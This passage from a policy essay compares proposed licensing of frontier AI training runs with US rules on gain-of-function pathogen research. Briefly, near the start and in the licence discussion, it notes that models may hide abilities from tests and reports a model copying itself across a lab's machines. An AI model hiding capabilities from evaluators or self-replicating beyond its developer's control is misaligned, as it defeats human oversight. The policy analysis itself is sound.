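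Repeated tests also help less than they seem to. If each of the five tests had a 30% chance of missing the ability, and the misses were independent, all five would miss it about one time in 400. But if the tests miss it because the model is hiding the ability, or because nobody has yet written the scaffolding that brings it out, they will probably all miss it together, and the chance of that is still close to 30%.

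A licence would not prevent some failures. A thief who takes the day 90 checkpoint can finish the post-training without approval. The company might improve a licensed model after the last test with new scaffolding or a little more training, unless the licence treats large changes as a new stage. A developer with a small model would never have to apply. The Qwen model that copied itself across Palisade's machines was probably trained with far less than the 10^26 FLOP at which most American proposals begin to apply.

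The agency also has to know that the company is using only the computing time the agency released. Belfield suggests regular usage reports from large data centres, and describes a proposal to send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to solve its puzzle in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing.

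### Who has to prove what

Testing would be imperfect under any of these laws, so it matters a lot who has to act when a test is inconclusive. Three proposals differ greatly on this.

| Proposal | Who must show what | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Khanna's bill | The developer must win approval to train, then to deploy | Training does not start |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill | The developer must take part in federal testing before deployment | Training goes ahead |
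| Anthropic's draft bill | The government must convince a court that catastrophe is imminent | Training and release go ahead |

Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025 is much narrower than the licensing they proposed in 2023. The Department of Energy would test advanced systems, and a company that deployed one without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day. Companies would not need permission to train a system. The rule probably would not cover models that a company kept for its own research either, and self-improvement would start there.

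Anthropic's draft bill puts the burden on the government to justify blocking a model. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026, after the company had circulated it in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the government could block a model's release or use only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to make the case to a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

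Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the independent evaluators. It would have to weigh the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, points out that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of not blocking the model.

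Suppose the best evidence puts the chance that a model has a dangerous ability at 30%. A licensing agency that wanted that chance below 5% would refuse, while a court that asked whether the danger was more likely than not would let the model go ahead. Between 5% and 50%, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof, and with current forecasts and tests that range probably covers most of the hard cases. The word "imminent" would make the court's test even stricter. The test could hardly ever be met on day 0, because a model that doesn't exist yet poses no imminent danger, and the draft's blocking power doesn't cover training anyway.

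A reasonable argument for Anthropic's arrangement is that a licence gives the executive branch power over a few named companies, and an official who disliked one of them could refuse to act on its application. In June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take its two best models offline. Hashim, a critic of the draft, describes the company as the target of "a capricious executive branch" that is now focused on protecting itself. But Congress could limit the agency's discretion with deadlines, written reasons and a quick appeal, without requiring the government to prove an imminent catastrophe.

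In June, Anthropic (2026) had offered lawmakers more options in its *Advanced AI Framework*. One would let an agency immediately impose an emergency restriction that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. This would suit a staged licence, because the agency could hold back the next stage for a month while a judge looked at the test results. The framework also called for standards for the independent evaluators, suggested licensing them, and considered assigning them to companies at random so that no company could shop for a lenient one. The October draft let evaluators certify themselves and take payment from the company they were checking, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, expects such evaluators to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit.

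Anthropic has since changed its position. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply by Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team. Cimino said that the draft put the June ideas into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company would like to see in law, partly because its ideas on pacing were so new. Anthropic also promised to rewrite the passage overriding state laws. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had asked for far too little in the draft, even as an opening offer. By the end of November, Amodei was proposing that the government should be able to block risky training runs, which is much closer to Khanna's position than to the draft.

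Critics mostly compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). LawAI notes that one sponsor, the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, has written that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos motivated her. The bill would have independent evaluators assess models. Unlike Anthropic's draft, it sets standards for those evaluators and requires them to be licensed. It does not require a licence for training.

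The definitions in the US House text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) are still a useful warning for anyone drafting a training licence. The bill covers a developer that has trained "or initiated the training of" a frontier model, but it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A company could argue that its model doesn't count until the run passes that figure, which would be day 29 in the example. Khanna's drafters could avoid the argument by writing "is planned to use".

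### Capture, capacity and delay

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The worry that big companies favor rules only they can afford to follow also applies to Khanna's bill, and OpenAI's early enthusiasm for licensing lends it some plausibility.

Khan (2026) makes a more careful version of the case in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a report from the Institute for Security and Technology that examines a federal framework OpenAI proposed in June. Khan calls the framework's audits and evaluations a "tollbooth" for a startup trying to reach the frontier, and says that an agency that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party.

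The barrier to smaller competitors seems the lesser problem with a training licence. A startup about to spend $300 million on a run can afford to write an application, though compulsory liability insurance could cost a small company proportionately more. Khanna says the bill came out of talks with METR, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Palisade, rather than from requests by AI executives. Industry influence through expertise is harder to avoid. Khan notes that the government lacks access to the models, the latest methods and the developers' talent. An agency would have to hire people from the companies it licenses, and some of them would expect to go back. Publishing each forecast next to the result would help, since outsiders could see whether the agency kept approving runs on bad forecasts.

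Khan points out that OpenAI's framework has a deadline after which a company may release its model even if the government has not finished testing it, so the testing requirement holds only to the extent that the agency has enough staff to finish in time. Under a licensing system, an understaffed agency would instead delay everyone's training runs. That is safer, but companies and their senators would complain loudly, and the agency might start approving runs just to clear the queue.

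The number of applications may be manageable. Belfield estimated in 2024 that regulators could focus on 5 to 10 companies, each doing one or two frontier runs a year, for at most 20 applications annually. If each application took five reviewers four months, the agency would need about 33 reviewers, close to the size of the EU's entire evaluation unit. The companies now move faster than that. Anthropic alone produced three leading models between February and June 2026, although they may share some of their pretraining. Placing auditors inside every laboratory would also take many more people, and few have the skills.

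A more basic difficulty is that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement. Khan argues that a duty to monitor something nobody can yet define cannot bind anyone until a measurement exists. Representative Whitesides made a similar point when he said that Washington is "essentially flying blind" on how fast AI is taking over AI training, according to his office. Congress met a similar problem with a 2022 law that required companies to report serious cyber incidents. Four years later, regulators still had not settled which incidents qualified. Because the ban in Khanna's bill would last until safeguards exist, every year the agency spent on definitions would extend it. Supporters may welcome this, and it would give companies a strong reason to help develop a measurement.

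The length of each review also matters. The Federal Aviation Administration normally has 180 days to decide on a rocket launch licence, which is longer than it would take to train and test the model in the example. A company could apply while its previous model was still in training, but it would then know less about the new one and its forecast would be worse. A review of 30 to 60 days looks feasible if the agency already knows the company's security and test methods and only has to examine what is new. The staged tests cover part of what a longer review would otherwise have to check.

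### Secret and foreign runs

A licensing rule can only stop runs that the agency knows about. Within the United States, a secret frontier run would be hard to hide, because 100,000 chips need a very large building and a lot of electricity. Belfield adds that the chip supply chain is easier to watch than the nuclear one. Many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, while each type of controlled nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide.

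Belfield admits that the scheme becomes much less attractive if scaling stops working, if algorithms get much more efficient, or if developers learn to spread training across many sites. Algorithms are already getting much more efficient, so a licence would need to cover smaller runs every year, which is also a problem for the EU's and MIRI's thresholds.

Foreign training runs are a bigger gap. Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition from China, wants enforceable international agreements and targeted export controls. Without an agreement, an American licence would not bind Alibaba or Z.ai. If the best open models, most of them Chinese, trail the best closed ones by four to eight months, a 60-day review uses up between a quarter and a half of that lead. That is a reason to keep reviews short, but a rival's model would not make an unsafe American one any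 safer.

### What the government can already do

Some of this might be possible without a new law. Biden's order used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies report their training runs, and another president could try that again. The White House's order of 2 June 2026 relies on voluntary clearance before release, according to Khan. The Commerce Department went furthest, issuing an export-control order in June against the two Anthropic models that Rep. Ted Lieu's office identifies as Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

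American export rules also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the country as an export, so an export control order could be very disruptive for a laboratory with many foreign researchers. But such an order concerns who gets access to a model or its technology, and a company that trained a model with American staff in an American data centre would not be exporting anything.

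Courts can also order people to stop doing something dangerous, and Calvin thinks Anthropic's draft would make such orders harder to get against AI developers. A judge would still want evidence of likely harm, which is hard to provide for a model that nobody has trained yet.

None of these powers lets an agency license training runs. If one tried to use them that way, it would face a 2022 Supreme Court ruling that regulators need clear authorisation from Congress before they make decisions of great economic and political importance. Congress would therefore have to explicitly grant the power to refuse a training run.

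## Pathogen research: judging an experiment by its expected result

The US government already turns down some experiments because of what they might produce, mostly by withholding funding. These are gain-of-function experiments, in which scientists alter an organism's genes to give it a new or stronger trait. Most of this research is harmless, but some of it makes a virus or bacterium spread more easily or cause worse disease. An official deciding whether to fund such an experiment is in much the same position as one judging a training run, because the dangerous pathogen or AI capability does not exist yet.

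The controversy grew in 2012, when two teams published experiments on H5N1 bird flu, which occasionally infects people but rarely passes between them. The teams altered the virus until it could spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble those of humans.

### From a pause to a prohibition

In the summer of 2014, one federal laboratory sent out live anthrax bacteria by mistake, and staff at another found live smallpox virus in a cold room. That October the U.S. Government (2014) paused new funding for projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause the severe lung diseases SARS and MERS, more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. The pause affected 21 projects, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), an audit by the U.S. Government Accountability Office. Officials expected to agree a permanent policy in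 less than a year, but the pause lasted until December 2017.

The *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) then introduced case-by-case review at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. The framework covered proposals "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use enhanced PPPs". A potential pandemic pathogen (PPP) would probably spread uncontrollably among people and make many of them seriously ill. The funding agency decided which proposals met this test and referred them to a departmental expert group. The group applied eight criteria, including whether a safer method could answer the same question, but could only make recommendations.

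The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) gave scientists and their universities more responsibility for spotting risky work. It also covered experiments that produced a dangerous result, even if nobody had expected it. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump ordered agencies to replace it and to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime.

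The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), prohibits federal funding for research on a biological agent if the research "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making the agent more harmful, more contagious or resistant to treatment, helping it infect new hosts, and reviving an extinct agent.

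| Rule | What triggers it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | A project "reasonably anticipated" to make one of three kinds of virus more dangerous | No new federal money |
| 2017 framework | A project "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pandemic pathogen | Expert review, then the funder decides |
| 2024 policy | A listed outcome that is "reasonably anticipated" or has happened | Review by the institution and the funder |
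| 2026 policy, upper tier | Seeking a listed outcome, achieving it, or a substantial risk of it | No federal money |
| 2026 policy, lower tier | Research that could potentially lead to a listed outcome | Review by a new independent body, normally within 90 days |

The policy gives agencies until 17 November 2026 to issue detailed guidance and universities until 16 January 2027 to set up review committees. The 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the new review body are in place.

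### How likely is "reasonably anticipated"?

The 2017 framework did not specify how likely a result had to be to require review. One expert told the auditors that some people could take "reasonably anticipated" to mean more likely than not, and others to mean certain. An experiment with a 20% chance of producing a pandemic virus would not require review under either reading. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the NIH institute that funds most of this work, told staff in its own guidance to refer doubtful cases.

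Even so, the expert group reviewed only three proposals in almost five years, all on influenza and all referred by NIAID. By July 2025 the total had risen to four, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). Three went ahead after changes and the other received no money. Over roughly the same period, NIH supported 200 to 300 projects a year on agents listed as especially dangerous. Most work on dangerous germs does not enhance them, so this gap doesn't prove that anybody avoided the review. But the group could examine only what a funder sent it, and by then the funder was already considering funding the project.

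One grant that NIH did not refer later became notorious. It funded EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, to study bat coronaviruses with partners in Wuhan. NIH officials told the auditors that the framework did not cover the viruses because nobody had shown that they could infect humans. The officials also said that they did not expect the experiments to make the viruses more dangerous to people. Both reasons were forecasts based on limited evidence.

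The federal government's biosecurity advisers, the NSABB (2023), wanted reviewers to focus on what an experiment might produce rather than on its method. They also thought the framework gave scientists and institutions too small a role in identifying risky work. The Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus* reports that they wanted the definition broadened to cover moderately contagious pathogens.

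The 2024 policy finally defined a "reasonably anticipated" result as one that relevant experts would expect "with a non-trivial likelihood". Results they would consider possible but highly unlikely do not count. The 2026 policy uses the same definition for research that has "the potential" to produce a listed outcome, so an experiment with a 20% chance of producing one clearly needs review. Whether the government may fund it depends on whether 20% is a "substantial risk". The policy does not define that term, so the new review body will have to decide case by case.

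Critics dislike this vagueness. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist, thinks it is meant to discourage all infectious disease research. The 2025 order had already halted 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The country's loss from stopping the riskier work is hard to estimate. Of eight experts the auditors interviewed for the 2026 report, four said such research had helped produce vaccines and treatments, and four disagreed.

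### Boston University's chimera

In October 2022 a team at Boston University posted a study of a chimera, a virus assembled from parts of two others. They had put the Omicron variant's spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells, onto a strain of the COVID-19 virus from early 2020. They wanted to know whether the spike explained why Omicron caused milder disease.

The team infected mice engineered to be vulnerable to the virus. The early strain killed all the mice given it, Omicron killed none, and the chimera killed 80%. This was a useful finding because it suggested that mutations outside the spike were largely responsible for Omicron's mildness. The team had also made a virus that had Omicron's ability to evade immunity and was far deadlier to mice than Omicron.

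The university denied that this was gain-of-function research, because the chimera was less deadly than the early strain. Lipsitch said it unquestionably was, but noted that the term covers many harmless experiments. The dispute is partly about the baseline, since the chimera was an enhanced Omicron but a weakened early strain, and the 2017 framework did not specify which comparison counted. The mouse results also could not show how dangerous the virus would be to people, since the early strain killed every mouse but only about one in a hundred infected people.

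The university and its funder also disagreed about whether the team should have asked first. An official at NIAID said that the team had not cleared the experiment with the institute, that the grant application had not described it, and that the institute would have wanted to discuss it. The university replied that it had paid for the experiment itself and had used the institute's money only for tools and methods. Its biosafety committee and the city's public health commission had approved the work. The university therefore believed it had no duty to tell the institute.

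The university had a fairly good case under the wording of the framework, because departmental review happened before funding and covered only what was in a proposal. But an oversight system that depends on scientists describing experiments years in advance will miss many ideas that come up later.

The Federal Select Agent Program did not cover the experiment either. Its rules are legally binding on anyone who handles a listed pathogen, whoever funds the work. In April 2021 an official at one institution voluntarily told the programme about a planned experiment that could have enhanced the COVID-19 virus. Seven months later, the programme listed chimeras that combine that virus with the original SARS virus. The Boston chimera combined two strains of the COVID-19 virus, so it was not on the list.

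The 2026 policy would catch more of this. A university that takes federal money for life sciences must now assess all its research in that field, including research it funds itself, and report risky projects to its main federal funder. But the report is due only once a year, so the funder might learn of the chimera many months after the mice had died. The prohibition also applies only to federally funded research.

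### Stopping when the result is a surprise

The 2026 policy requires a much faster response for federally funded work. If at any time the research "may meet" the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, the lead scientist must halt it immediately and notify the university and the funder within 24 hours. After a failure to "recognize and report" an unexpected dangerous result, both the scientist and the institution can lose their current funding and be ineligible for new grants for up to five years.

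A 2001 experiment shows why this duty is needed. Australian scientists trying to control pest mice by making them infertile added a gene to the mousepox virus and produced a strain that could kill vaccinated mice. They had not sought that result, and few experts would have called it a substantial risk beforehand. Of the three verbs in the 2026 test, only "achieves" would have covered it, and only after the virus existed. A rule based on results has the same timing problem as a ban on an AI capability. Under the duty to stop, however, the scientists could not go on to make more of the virus or test it further.

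The penalty is also better designed than it looks. It punishes failure to notice or report, so a scientist who gets an unexpected dangerous result and reports it that day should be able to keep the lab's funding. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by contrast, makes possession itself an offence. But the biologists' rule may also punish scientists who honestly fail to recognise a result that experts would argue about.

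Stopping rules can fail even when they set a numerical threshold. In 2016 NIH told EcoHealth to stop its experiments and notify the agency if any of its altered viruses grew more than ten times as well as the original strain. In a later experiment, mice infected with an altered virus became sicker than those infected with the original. In October 2021 an NIH official told Congress that the result was unexpected and that EcoHealth had not reported it right away, although the grant required it to. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the result in a routine filing in April 2018. (NIH said the viruses were too different from the one behind COVID-19 to have caused the pandemic.) If EcoHealth is right, NIH had the information for three and a half years without acting on it. OpenAI likewise had information for several weeks before the July break-in without acting on it.

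### Forecasting a virus and forecasting a model

Biologists have a better basis for forecasting results than AI developers do. The 2026 list of seven outcomes is short because biologists understand fairly well how a germ can become more dangerous. The plan alone often reveals the risk. If a team proposes to pass a flu virus from ferret to ferret and keep whatever spreads best, a reviewer can predict without a statistical model that the virus will probably become more transmissible. Guidance for the 2024 policy, reproduced by Texas Tech University, could even describe types of experiment that normally fall outside the strictest category, such as studies of how viruses bind to human cells. The Boston team could reasonably have guessed that its chimera would be somewhere between its two parents.

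An application to train a large model contains much less information about the expected result than a pathogen proposal does, because the same chips, data and methods serve every purpose. A test based on what a project "seeks" would have missed Mythos Preview's hacking ability. A test based on "non-trivial likelihood" would cover too much, because a developer could seldom rule out any of several worrying abilities in its largest run yet. The pathogen test sent four projects to the expert group in over seven years. For frontier AI, it would probably send every run, which would amount to a general licensing requirement.

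Reviewers can also change an experiment more easily than they can change a training run. One of the three influenza projects in the 2023 audit went ahead after the scientists found a method that did not involve an enhanced virus but could still answer much of their question. An AI developer can make few such changes, because the skills a model would use to copy itself are also those of a good programmer.

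In both fields, the person making the forecast usually wants the project to go ahead. To correct for this, the 2026 policy requires scientists to attest to their assessments in writing and a university official to certify each application, and it lets the review body audit up to a quarter of the assessments that found no problem. Outside virologists can also form their own view by reading a protocol, but an outside AI expert would need the company's small models, or at least its results from them.

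Belfield estimates that there are at most 20 frontier training runs a year, far fewer than the number of NIH projects on dangerous agents, so an AI regulator could examine every run closely. Altering a virus is also easier to hide than a frontier run, because it takes only a modest laboratory and a few skilled people. Knowledge also spreads more easily in biology, because another laboratory may be able to rebuild an altered virus from its published genetic sequence, whereas a paper describing a model does not contain its weights.

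On the other hand, biologists start with containment. The Boston team knew from the start that it was handling a dangerous virus, so it worked in a high-security laboratory, which would have provided protection whether or not the team's forecast was right. AI companies do much of their training and testing on ordinary networked computers, as the July incidents showed.

The biggest difference between pathogen research and AI development is funding. Few university laboratories could survive five years without federal grants, so the government can enforce its policy without prosecuting anybody. The leading AI companies raise their money from investors and customers, so losing a research grant would barely affect them. Federal contracts give the government some influence over these companies, but not enough to make one abandon a model it expects to earn billions. Even in biology, the government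 can't use grants to influence laboratories that don't depend on federal money. According to a footnote in the 2026 policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States would require further legislation.
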